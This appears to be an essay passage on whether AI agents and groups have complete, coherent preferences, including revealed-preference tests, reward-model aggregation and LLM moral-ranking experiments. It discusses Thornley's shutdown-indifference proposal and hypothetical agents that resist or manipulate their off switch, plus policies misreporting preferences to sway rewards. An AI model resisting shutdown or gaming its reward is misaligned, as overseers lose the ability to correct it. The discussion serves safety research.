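The dispute matters to AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. Such an agent might have no reason to interfere with its off switch. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, this lack of preference won't last.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley had already criticised the usual argument for expecting complete preferences. According to that argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse by its own standards than another available strategy, and advanced agents won't do that. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, in which a short-sighted agent refuses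 any trade that one of its utility functions ranks below what it already has.

Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. An agent rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose an agent with John's and David's utility functions has a mushroom pizza and knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. It won't keep the mushroom pizza, because pepperoni is better by both functions. It can stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and it still has no preference between those two, so its preferences remain incomplete.

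A short-sighted agent can't follow this rule, but Thornley argues that it has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed. Only a far-sighted designer would see the loss, and committing the agent to a complete ordering doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would later lead to an offer of A+, a better version of A. The other half, choosing A would later lead to an offer of B+, a better version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is.

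Wentworth answered that an agent can be far-sighted without knowing which trades it will get. When somebody offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will come later. Wentworth suspected that Thornley's examples work because small decision trees implicitly rule out most trades. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni half the time, and the agent would accept that offer with probability p, then choosing anchovy gives a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and otherwise anchovy. The agent can compare this lottery with mushroom and reject whichever is worse.

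Wentworth also objected that in all these examples the agent is merely indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and filling them. Thornley conceded that this remains a problem, because an indifferent agent might complete its preferences for no particular reason. Another participant suggested that the Caprice Rule just fills the gaps slowly, by adding a preference with each choice. Thornley agreed that earlier choices can limit later ones, but thought the process might take a very long time or never finish.

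The Caprice Rule suits a single agent better than a group of separate members. After the pair trades mushroom for anchovy, the rule allows them to stop there, which leaves John with a utility of 1, down from 2. He gains on average only if they go on to pepperoni more than half the time, while David gains whether or not they do. If John can still use his veto, he will want the probability of going on to pepperoni fixed before he gives up the mushroom pizza, so the members still have something to negotiate.

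Wentworth and Lorell's argument faces a different difficulty when applied to a single agent. In the three-offer example, for any given sequence of offers, the contract never swaps mushroom for pepperoni, only anchovy for one of them or the reverse. The agent has no preference between anchovy and either of the others, so it would find no improvement if it compared results sequence by sequence. The improvement appears only in the overall chances. It is real for John and David because they care about their average utilities. For a single agent with incomplete preferences, it depends on Stochastic Dominance, a disputed principle that favours a gamble with better overall chances. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend this principle against Statewise Maximality, a rival that compares gambles one state of the world at a time. If they are right,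 Wentworth and Lorell can call the contract an improvement even for a single agent.

### Petersen's theorem

Petersen gave Thornley's side of the argument a formal basis in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen allows the agent's preferences to be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. The paper starts from Strong Maximality, a rule Bradley proposed for such agents in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule discards every option worse than another available one, and then every option the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one.

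Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans that still pass and picks one that none of the others beat earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers decision trees of any size, including those in which chance determines the next offer. This answers Wentworth's complaint about small trees, provided the agent has some probabilities for what may happen.

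The rule would be less interesting if it gradually forced the agent into a complete ordering, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree or has probabilities for the unknown parts. It also doesn't happen when the tree continues in ways the agent never considered, as long as the same final options remain available. New options can cause some trammelling, but only up to a limit. If the options fall into classes, and each option is comparable to all those in its own class and to no others, the agent always remains free to choose between the best options of different classes. Petersen did not work out the case that combines unforeseen continuations with chance events.

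Wentworth read the proof and objected that the rule completes the agent's preferences at the start. The agent somehow picks one acceptable plan and from then on acts as if it had a complete ordering that favours that plan. It might settle on a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, and then stop its operators from pressing it. The fact that the agent could have picked another plan did little to reassure Wentworth, who cared about what it would actually do.

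Petersen replied that choosing a plan is not the same as preferring it. In one example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. No utility function fits the mule's choices in a variation of this example. Offered a small pile of hay, a large pile of hay and a small bucket of water, the mule takes the large pile or the bucket, but never the small pile. A utility function would have to rank the large pile and the small bucket equally to explain this. But the mule prefers a large bucket of water to a small one, so if they were tied, it would always choose the large bucket over both of them. Offered all three, it may still pick the large pile of hay.

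Another participant described an agent that can choose A or B, and can later trade B for A+. Dynamic Strong Maximality makes it choose B first, although it has no preference between A and B. If the off switch is pressed in B but not in A or A+, the agent will reliably act in a way that affects the switch. Petersen answered that the agent may still end with B or A+ and has no reason to favour either. Petersen also said that Thornley's full proposal adds conditions to stop the agent manipulating the switch.

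Both sides seem right about different things. Petersen's agent has no single ordering across all the plans it might adopt, but an observer who watches one long run may see nothing that contradicts such an ordering. To detect that it is missing, the observer would have to restart the agent from the same point many times and see whether it adopts different plans. So a long record of consistent behaviour by a group with vetoes doesn't show that its members have struck a bargain.

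### The search for a theorem about markets

Wentworth originally wanted to know what utility function, if any, the world's financial markets have. Economists seemed likely to have studied this, so Ryan Kidd and a colleague reviewed the literature on representative agents. They were looking for a theorem about what a market's traders must be like, assuming only that the market's choices are coherent. Such a theorem would show whether most combinations of traders are incoherent.

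They found none. The theorems of Gorman and of Jackson and Yariv both assume much more about the market than coherence. A bounty for a suitable theorem also produced nothing. An economics student they asked thought that economists mostly study representative agents to measure welfare or simplify models, which would explain why few had tried to prove such a result.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem comes closer than this search suggests, but it works in the opposite direction, from members to totals, and its members can't sign contracts about future trades. It also doesn't cover who gets what. Soares suggests that a market of capable traders would have preferences over complete allocations, so that a pepper for Alice and a pepper for Bob count as different results. Such a market could look inconsistent to someone who saw only the totals.

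Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists with the claim that anyone who can prove a real market has no utility function should be able to get rich. If the traders block each other's gains, a third party could arrange a contract between them and keep a share of the profit. This works only if arranging the contract costs less than it brings in, so a market can lack a utility function for years if its traders are too numerous, or too suspicious of each other, to be worth organising.

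### Who would make the contract?

Separate language-model agents could, in principle, bargain for themselves. They can estimate what offers will come, put terms in writing and deal with each other repeatedly. Parts of a single network are much less able to bargain. For example, the small controllers that steer the simulated robot in the first section have no way to promise each other anything.

A commenter on *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* explains why bargains within one mind may be difficult even if its parts can trade. Neighbouring parts may deal with each other directly, but distant ones need a chain of intermediaries, and every link has to be worthwhile for those involved. The mind might manage one important deal by adjusting everything else to fit it, but it couldn't do this for thousands of deals at once. Soares accepts part of this in the dialogue,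 where he grants that a pancreas and a thalamus won't arrange side payments, and that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. His claim is about members that are roughly as clever as people and strongly motivated to get more.

A designer can complete the preferences without any negotiation, for instance by replacing the vetoes with a weighted sum, or can choose to leave them incomplete. Thornley wants to use the formal conditions of decision theory as specifications for designing and training agents, and would deliberately include gaps in the agents' preferences. The designer then decides whether there is a final ordering and what it is, and the result need not benefit every member.

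Training doesn't require the members' consent either. If the reward were the sum of John's and David's utilities, training would favour the plain contract over the randomised one, because its total is slightly higher (6.59 against 6.56), even though David prefers the randomised one. If the reward were John's utility alone, there would be no incentive to preserve David's vetoes. So a trained group may well have something close to one utility function, but that function would come from the reward and could leave out some members' preferences.

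Training can only complete preferences that affect the reward in the situations it covers. If no training task offers pepperoni for anchovy, the group has no pressure to settle that comparison, and the veto may remain when someone first makes the offer after deployment. Developers should also be wary of relying on a gap in the preferences for safety if it survived only because no task touched it, since further training on a task that does could close it. In 2023 Thornley was still unsure how much of an obstacle training would be.

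## How can one test whether a group's choices fit a single ordering?

A developer often can't tell from how a group was built whether it has one ordering, so they have to look at what it chooses. Economists have developed tests for purchases at different prices, while psychologists and statisticians have mostly worked on repeated choices between pairs of options.

### Purchases at different prices

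The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, so it can miss a cycle that runs through three. Suppose an agent has 2 credits a day and spends them all on one unit of one good:

| | Block of tokens | Search | Minute of processor time | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Block |
| Day 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Search |
| Day 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Minute |

The agent seems to prefer a block to a search, a search to a minute, and a minute to a block. Yet its choices on any two days are consistent with each other. For example, it chose the block when it could have had the search, but it could not have had the block on the day it chose the search.

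The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out certain cycles in a buyer's choices. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, call x revealed preferred to y if the buyer chose x when y cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. GARP forbids any chain of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

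Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the amount of each good satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 and which came up with Policies A and B, is the converse: any finite record that satisfies GARP fits such a function, and the function can be concave as well as continuous. The test comes down to finding a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that

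uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

for every pair of purchases s and t, where pₜ is the price list and xₜ the bundle. The number λₜ is the value of an extra credit at the time. These are the inequalities that Cherchye and colleagues applied to Spanish households, and a linear program can solve them quickly. The solution also provides a utility function, U(x) = min over t of uₜ + λₜpₜ·(x − xₜ).

Take Policy A from the second section, which bought 4 blocks and 2 searches on Monday and 4 blocks and 3 searches on Tuesday. Its Tuesday bundle would have cost 1 credit too much on Monday, and its Monday bundle would have left 2 credits over on Tuesday. With Monday's utility set at 0, the inequalities become u ≤ λ(Monday) and 0 ≤ u − 2λ(Tuesday), where u is Tuesday's utility. The values u = 2, λ(Monday) = 2 and λ(Tuesday) = 1 satisfy both. For b blocks and s searches, they give

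U(b, s) = min(4b + 2s − 20, b + 2s − 8).

The highest score of any affordable bundle is 0 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, and A bought a bundle with that score each day.

The combined purchases of A and B have no such solution. Together, A and B could have bought each day's goods on the other day with 1 credit left over, so Tuesday's utility would have to be both lower and higher than Monday's.

Even when a solution exists, the data don't determine a unique utility function. Setting λ(Monday) to 3 gives a second function that fits A's two purchases equally well. The first function ranks 4.5 blocks and 3 searches above 3 blocks and 5 searches, but the second reverses that order. A developer who wants to predict A's choice between those bundles needs more observations.

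Dziewulski and colleagues point out that if any ordering fits the purchases, and some small change can always make the chooser slightly better off, then a concave utility function fits too. The test therefore can't detect a chooser that dislikes mixtures of goods. Also, when goods come only in whole units, a utility maximiser may violate GARP. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, this problem disappears if the chooser can also buy at least one divisible good, even one that the observer doesn't see. For agents, that good might be credits that they can save in any amount.

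### How far from consistent?

Data either satisfy GARP or violate it, and one small mistake in a thousand purchases is enough to violate it. Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how severe the violations are. To compute it, we shrink every budget to a fraction e of its true size and count another bundle as one the buyer turned down only if the buyer could still have afforded it on the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

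For A and B together, the total rejected each day cost 19 of the 20 credits, so the index is 0.95. This means that under some utility function, the group always did at least as well as it could have with 95% of its budget. The agent whose choices formed a cycle scores 0.5, because each day it turned down something that cost half as much as what it bought.

The meaning of a score of 0.95 depends on how hard the test was. Suppose a buyer with 20 credits picks a random point on its budget line each day, at Monday's and Tuesday's prices. It violates GARP only if it buys more than 6⅔ blocks on Monday and more than 6⅔ searches on Tuesday, and the chance of both is one in nine. A random buyer would therefore get a perfect score eight times out of nine. With more goods and more budgets, a perfect score by chance becomes less likely. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes this point about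 an experiment with only two goods and relatively few budgets, in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997.

The index can also equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose a buyer chooses x when y costs exactly the same, and later chooses y when x is cheaper. Shrinking the first budget by any amount, however small, removes the contradiction, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that this has zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the buyer spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on the current prices and budget. Round prices, such as 1 and 2 credits, make exact ties much more likely. A tester can instead calculate how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistent choices. That amount is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

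With either measure, a single number for the whole record gives little information about where the inconsistencies are. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes a version with a separate efficiency coefficient for each purchase, which can help locate them.

Andrews suggests using 1 minus the index as a training penalty, since calculating it requires no human labels. If that were done, I would put less trust in a good score at the prices used in training, and test the group at other prices. The tester should also keep the prompt's role fixed, because a model may have good reason to choose differently as an economist than as a cook. For a group, the split of the budget has to stay fixed too, since the ordering may change with it.

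### Groups that waste no opportunities

A group can fail GARP even if all its decisions are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no affordable alternative would be better for one member and at least as good for all the others. The purchases of A and B meet this standard because both face the same prices, each buys what it likes best, and neither cares what the other buys.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what efficiency alone implies for a group's total demand. Their test uses the matrix S of price responses, with entries

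Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ·∂xᵢ/∂y,

where xᵢ is the total purchase of good i, pⱼ the price of good j and y the budget. The second term compensates for the purchasing power lost when the price rises. For a single chooser, S is symmetric: the compensated effect of the token price on searches equals that of the search price on tokens. For an efficient group with H members,

S = Σ + R,

where Σ is symmetric and R has rank at most H − 1.

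The reason is that an efficient group acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the weights may depend on prices and the budget. If the weights were fixed, the group would act as a single chooser with one of Samuelson's indices, and S would equal Σ. With two members, only the first member's share of the total weight can change. This change adds aᵢbⱼ to the effect of price j on good i, where aᵢ is the effect of the share on the purchase of good i and bⱼ is the compensated effect of price j on the share. A matrix of such products has rank one. With H members, H − 1 weights can move independently, and each contributes one such matrix.

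To test the condition, we swap the rows and columns of S to get its transpose, then subtract the transpose from S. The symmetric part cancels, and Chiappori and Ekeland show that the remainder has rank at most 2(H − 1), where H is the number of members. The rank is zero for a single chooser and at most two for a pair, so a rank of four implies that an efficient group has at least three members.

The rank of this difference is always even, and it must be smaller than the number of goods because the group spends its whole budget and responds only to relative prices. A pair can therefore fail the rank test only if there are at least five goods, and three members only if there are at least seven. The full condition also requires Σ to have the negative own-price effects of a single chooser's demand, and it restricts the total whenever there are more goods than members. Chiappori and Ekeland prove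 that, at least near a given price list, any smooth total that satisfies the full condition could have come from an efficient group of that size.

Browning and Chiappori applied the theory to Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they did not reject any of the conditions for an efficient pair. One would expect this pattern if couples are two choosers who bargain well. The result for people living alone also makes it less likely that couples failed the symmetry test merely because the whole theory of demand is wrong.

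A high rank can also result from a lack of cooperation. Suppose two agents share a search index, but each decides alone how much to pay towards it. They may buy too little because neither considers the other's benefit. When couples behave this way, R can have any rank from one up to the number of shared goods, according to work by Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston that Chiappori and Ekeland cite. A rank of four might therefore come from three agents that cooperate or from two that don't.

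The rank test also needs a good estimate of how demand responds to every price. An engineer can get one by varying prices on purpose, but rarely from an ordinary log. Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen developed a version that works on a finite set of recorded purchases. It has to search over ways of dividing the purchases among the members, so it uses integer programming, which is usually slower than the linear program for a single chooser.

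### When can we recover the members' preferences?

*The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) shows that an efficient group's total demand generally doesn't reveal its members' preferences, because many combinations of preferences and weights lead to the same demand. But if each member has at least one good they never consume, an observer can usually recover what matters for the members' welfare.

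For example, the coding agent might never pay for image generation, and the research agent might never pay for compiling. If the price of images rises and the coding agent buys less of something, the cause must be a change in how the two agents divide their resources, because the coding agent doesn't use images. Such price changes help separate the agents' preferences from their bargaining, but the observer has to know in advance which agent doesn't use which good.

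How much one can recover from total demand depends on whether the members share the goods. If they share all of them, one can recover each member's ranking of bundles and, for any chosen scale of utilities, the weights. If some goods are private, one can recover only how well off each member is at different prices after the bargaining, which is still enough to tell whether a price change helps or harms a particular member.

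The method fails in some special cases, including a group that always acts like a single consumer, such as the one with a central allocator. A group that passes the test for a single ordering is therefore one of the hardest to understand from its total alone.

### Repeated choices between pairs

Many groups never face prices. A developer can instead offer two options at a time and record how often the group chooses each, or read the probabilities directly if the group is a model or an ensemble. P(A over B) is the probability that the group chooses A when offered A and B. Some inconsistency is normal, so the developer has to decide how much to allow.

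Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied three standards to the choices of five language models:

- The weak utility model requires one order of all the options such that, for every pair, the group chooses the higher option at least half the time.
- The high certainty model requires it to do so at least nine times in ten.
- The random utility model requires the choices to be draws from a fixed mixture of rankings. This implies that P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) lies between 0 and 1 for any three options.

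To derive the last condition, suppose that the group always follows one ranking, so that each probability is 0 or 1. The expression could equal 2 only if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. It could equal −1 only if all three results were reversed. Both are cycles, which no ranking allows, so every ranking gives 0 or 1. The average over a mixture of rankings must therefore lie between 0 and 1. With five options or fewer, these conditions guarantee that some mixture fits. With six or more, additional conditions are needed.

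The models don't form a simple scale from lenient to strict:

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No (1.1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No | No (1.5) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | No | Yes (0.8) |

In the second row, a group that always prefers A to B and B to C can't be drawing from a mixture of rankings, because every ranking in the mixture would put A above C. The occasional choice of C over A must be some other kind of error. In the last row, every majority is part of a cycle, but the choices could still come from members with consistent rankings. The three coding policies whose majority votes formed a cycle are another example. If the agent draws one of them at random for each choice, the expression equals 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

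The random utility model is the natural test for a group that follows a randomly drawn member. If such a group fails, either some member has no fixed ranking or the chance of drawing each member depends on the question. Passing doesn't reveal the members' rankings, though. Every pair of options splits evenly if half the members rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, but also if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B.

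A group that makes every choice by coin toss satisfies both the random utility model and the weak utility model, although it has no meaningful preferences. It fails the high certainty model, but so does a group that has one clear ordering and applies it with ordinary noise, so it's worth testing all three.

The number of options also matters. If each pair has a random winner, three options produce a consistent order three times out of four. With seven options, as in the experiment by Wasson and colleagues, only 5,040 of about 2.1 million possible patterns of winners are consistent, or one in 416. One consistent result with seven options is therefore much better evidence of an ordering than several with three.

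### Fitted utilities

Researchers often skip these tests and fit a utility to each option directly. The most common method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

This is the noisy choice model from the first section, applied to two options with β set to 1. The fitting procedure selects the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

The Thurstone model has a different account of the noise. Each time the chooser compares two options, it evaluates each with a random error from a bell curve and picks the higher result. If the average values are μ(A) and μ(B), and the errors are independent with standard deviations σ(A) and σ(B), then

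P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

When the error is the same size for every option, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models usually give similar predictions. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, because the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to give 9 to 1. Thurstone predicts 91%. Both models therefore require much more than an ordering, since the strength of each preference must also be consistent with the strengths of the others.

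A fitted model always produces a ranking (perhaps with ties), whether or not the data contain one. Applied to the three coding policies, Bradley–Terry gives all the options the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair, but the real split is two to one. Other failures are harder to notice. Suppose a group chooses among nine options in three tiers of three. It always prefers an option from a higher tier, but its preferences within each tier form a cycle. A ranking has to get only one pair wrong in each tier, so it can predict 33 of the 36 choices (92%) even though no tier has an internal order. Someone who reported only the accuracy would probably conclude that the group had a utility function.

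One should check the model's assumptions as well as its accuracy. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C should equal the log-odds of choosing A over C, apart from sampling error.

### One score for a mixed population

Developers train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies, by fitting Bradley–Terry to comparisons from many people or judges. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when those judges disagree and the model's input doesn't identify who made each comparison, the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count, which here means an option's average chance of winning against the others.

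The proof depends on a property of the best fit. If the data contain every pair equally often, the fitted model must give each option the same average chance of winning as it has in the data. Otherwise, raising or lowering that option's utility would improve the fit. In the model, an option with a higher utility also has a higher average chance of winning. So the order of the utilities must be the order of the averages. (The actual theorem adds a small penalty on large utilities, which ensures that a best fit exists but doesn't affect the order.)

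Suppose 55% of the members rank three replies A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. In a vote, A beats B and C with 55% each, and B beats C unanimously. The majority therefore has a consistent ordering with A at the top. The fit puts B first:

| | Wins against the other two replies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% and 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% and 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% and 0% | 22.5% |

The best-fitting utilities I calculated for this case imply that B beats A 63% of the time, but it actually does so 45% of the time. A chatbot trained to maximise these utilities as its reward would give reply B, and no one could tell from the reward alone that most members prefer A.

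B wins only because C is in the data. Without C, A has the higher utility, so the fitted reward violates Independence, as a Borda vote does. Members can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favour A claim to rank the replies A, C, B, the averages become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that human annotators have an incentive to do this. Policies would have the same incentive if their training rewarded them for influencing the result.

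Borda count can be a reasonable rule, and many people would consider B a reasonable compromise because it is nobody's last choice. But Borda scores shouldn't be treated as the group's average utility. The two give the same order if members' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild extra condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can in general recover the average-utility order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their main example, a chatbot advises students about college. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, while the information is very valuable to the rest. Comparisons show which answer each user prefers but not how strongly, so the fitted reward is higher for answers that leave the grants out.

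They also propose a way to detect such mixtures. Their reward model learns a distribution of utilities for each reply instead of a single utility. If differences between replies account for most of the variation in utility, a single score per reply loses little. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the two combined. Careless annotators could also produce a low figure, so the drop after combining the data is better evidence of a mixture.

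A standard reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness data. Scoring each reply by the low end of its learned distribution reduced the rate to 13.4% in one version of the method. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

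### How much of the data is cyclic?

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives a method that ranks options from pairwise choices and also measures how incoherent those choices are. It starts from a margin for each pair, such as the share of choices for A minus the share for B. It then splits the margins into a part that comes from differences between the options' scores and a cyclic part, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The two parts are perpendicular, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original margins.

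Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 0.5. If the margins came from scores, A's lead over C would be the sum of the other two, which is 2. It falls short by 1.5. The method spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three pairs, with 0.5 going round the circle from A to B to C and back to A:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
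| Ranking part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cyclic part | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. It accounts for two thirds of the sum of the squared margins, and the cyclic part accounts for the other third.

In this example every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, so the weak utility model fits perfectly. The cyclic part arises because the margin of A over C doesn't equal the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C. When margins are differences between shares, the random utility condition is equivalent to the discrepancy for any three options lying between −1 and 1. The discrepancy here is 1.5, so no mixture of rankings could have produced these choices. By contrast, the three coding policies have a discrepancy of exactly 1, which a mixture can produce, but their margins are entirely cyclic. With log-odds as margins, the cyclic part is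 zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds.

The ranking part can differ from the majority's ranking. In the population split 55 to 45, the margins are 0.1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C, so the majority puts A first. About two thirds of the squared margins again fit a ranking, but that ranking puts B first, because the method generalises the Borda count to data with missing comparisons. A large ranking part therefore doesn't guarantee that its top option would win a majority vote.

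Jiang and colleagues regard the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. That size has to be compared with what noise alone would produce. With n options and equal, independent noise on every pair, the cyclic part makes up an average of 1 − 2/n of the sum of squared margins, which is one third for three options and 80% for ten. A cyclic share of one third would therefore be good evidence of an underlying ranking with ten options, but not with three.

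It also matters where the cycles occur. Jiang and colleagues imagine a panel of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. With nine options in three such tiers and every margin equal to 1, cycles account for one third of the sum of squared margins, and three quarters of that third comes from pairs in the same tier. A developer could rely on such a group to choose a better tier over a worse one, but not to choose consistently within a tier.

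If some pairs of options were never compared, checking three options at a time can miss a cycle. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every triangle of compared options is consistent, but the margins around a longer loop are not. If every pair has been compared, consistency in every triangle guarantees a consistent ranking of all the options. For incomplete data, their method separates inconsistency around longer loops from inconsistency within triangles. Finding the ranking takes only a least-squares calculation, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is NP-hard.

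## Can averaging produce an ordering that no member holds?

Averaging just two sets of choices can produce an ordering that matches neither. Suppose a coding agent can patch a bug (A), rewrite the module (B) or ask the user (C). A tester asks it to choose between two of these options at a time, then repeats the questions with a second version of the prompt.

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Majority choices |
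|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Under each prompt, the agent's majority choices form a cycle. Its choice probabilities also don't fit a random utility model, which requires P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) to lie between 0 and 1. This expression equals 1.4 for the first prompt and −0.1 for the second. When the probabilities are averaged across the two prompts, the cycle disappears and the requirement is met. An agent that followed the ranking A, B, C 65% of the time and the reverse ranking 35% of the time would produce exactly these averages, but the actual agent doesn't behave that way under either prompt.

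The two failures lie on opposite sides of the permitted range, so their average can fall inside it. The average of two sets of probabilities that fit a random utility model always fits one too, so averaging can create a fit to this model but never remove one, as Wasson and colleagues point out. With the weak utility model, which only requires majorities to follow one order, averaging can do either. In their example, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and A to C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which fits the order A, B, C, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in the other, which fits the order B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

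The high certainty model is much harder to satisfy by accident. The average of two probabilities can reach 0.9 only if both are at least 0.8, so both prompts must already produce the same order.

Whether the order A, B, C is an illusion depends on what the two rows are. If they are two models in an ensemble that averages probabilities, the ensemble chooses A over B 65% of the time and has an order that neither model has. If they are two prompts and the developer will use only one of them, no system chooses with the averaged probabilities.

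Averaging may also reveal an order that a bias was hiding. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each at odds of 2.45 to 1, but being listed first multiplies an option's odds by 3.67. If prompt 1 lists A before B, B before C and C before A, and prompt 2 reverses each pair, the agent produces the numbers in the table. The order A, B, C is then a fair description of its preferences, and the circles come from the order in which the prompts list the options. To tell whether this is what happened, the tester has to keep the two rows separate and know how the prompts differed.

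### Moral choices in sixty sets

Wasson and colleagues ran into this problem with five language models. Each model read two one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour and answered "1" or "2" to say which was morally worse. Each behaviour violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For example, one description has a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care), and another has the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

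Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of sentences, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, so they didn't have to repeat each question many times.

| Sets out of 12 that fit | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
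|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Random choices among seven options are rarely consistent, so 36 consistent results out of 60 is good evidence that the choices have some structure. But swapping the order of the two sentences changed a model's ranking, or its cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In the fourth block, Grok ranked the physical care violation as the worst of the seven with one order and the second least bad with the other. Differences between blocks are less worrying, since each block uses different sentences.

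The random utility result is probably less serious than it looks. When researchers read the probabilities directly, there is no sampling error to allow for, so a set can fail because of a tiny violation. At least one of GPT-5.2's sets failed the random utility test but passed the high certainty test.

The researchers then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. With the averages, four of the five models had a consistent order and fitted a random utility model. One of the four was Gemini, which hadn't fitted one in any single set. All four orders put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier experiment. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that models from four companies share a stable moral hierarchy.

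However, none of the averages passed the high certainty test. An average across 12 sets can reach 0.9 on a pair only if at most two sets have a majority against the order on that pair, so passing would have been real evidence of agreement.

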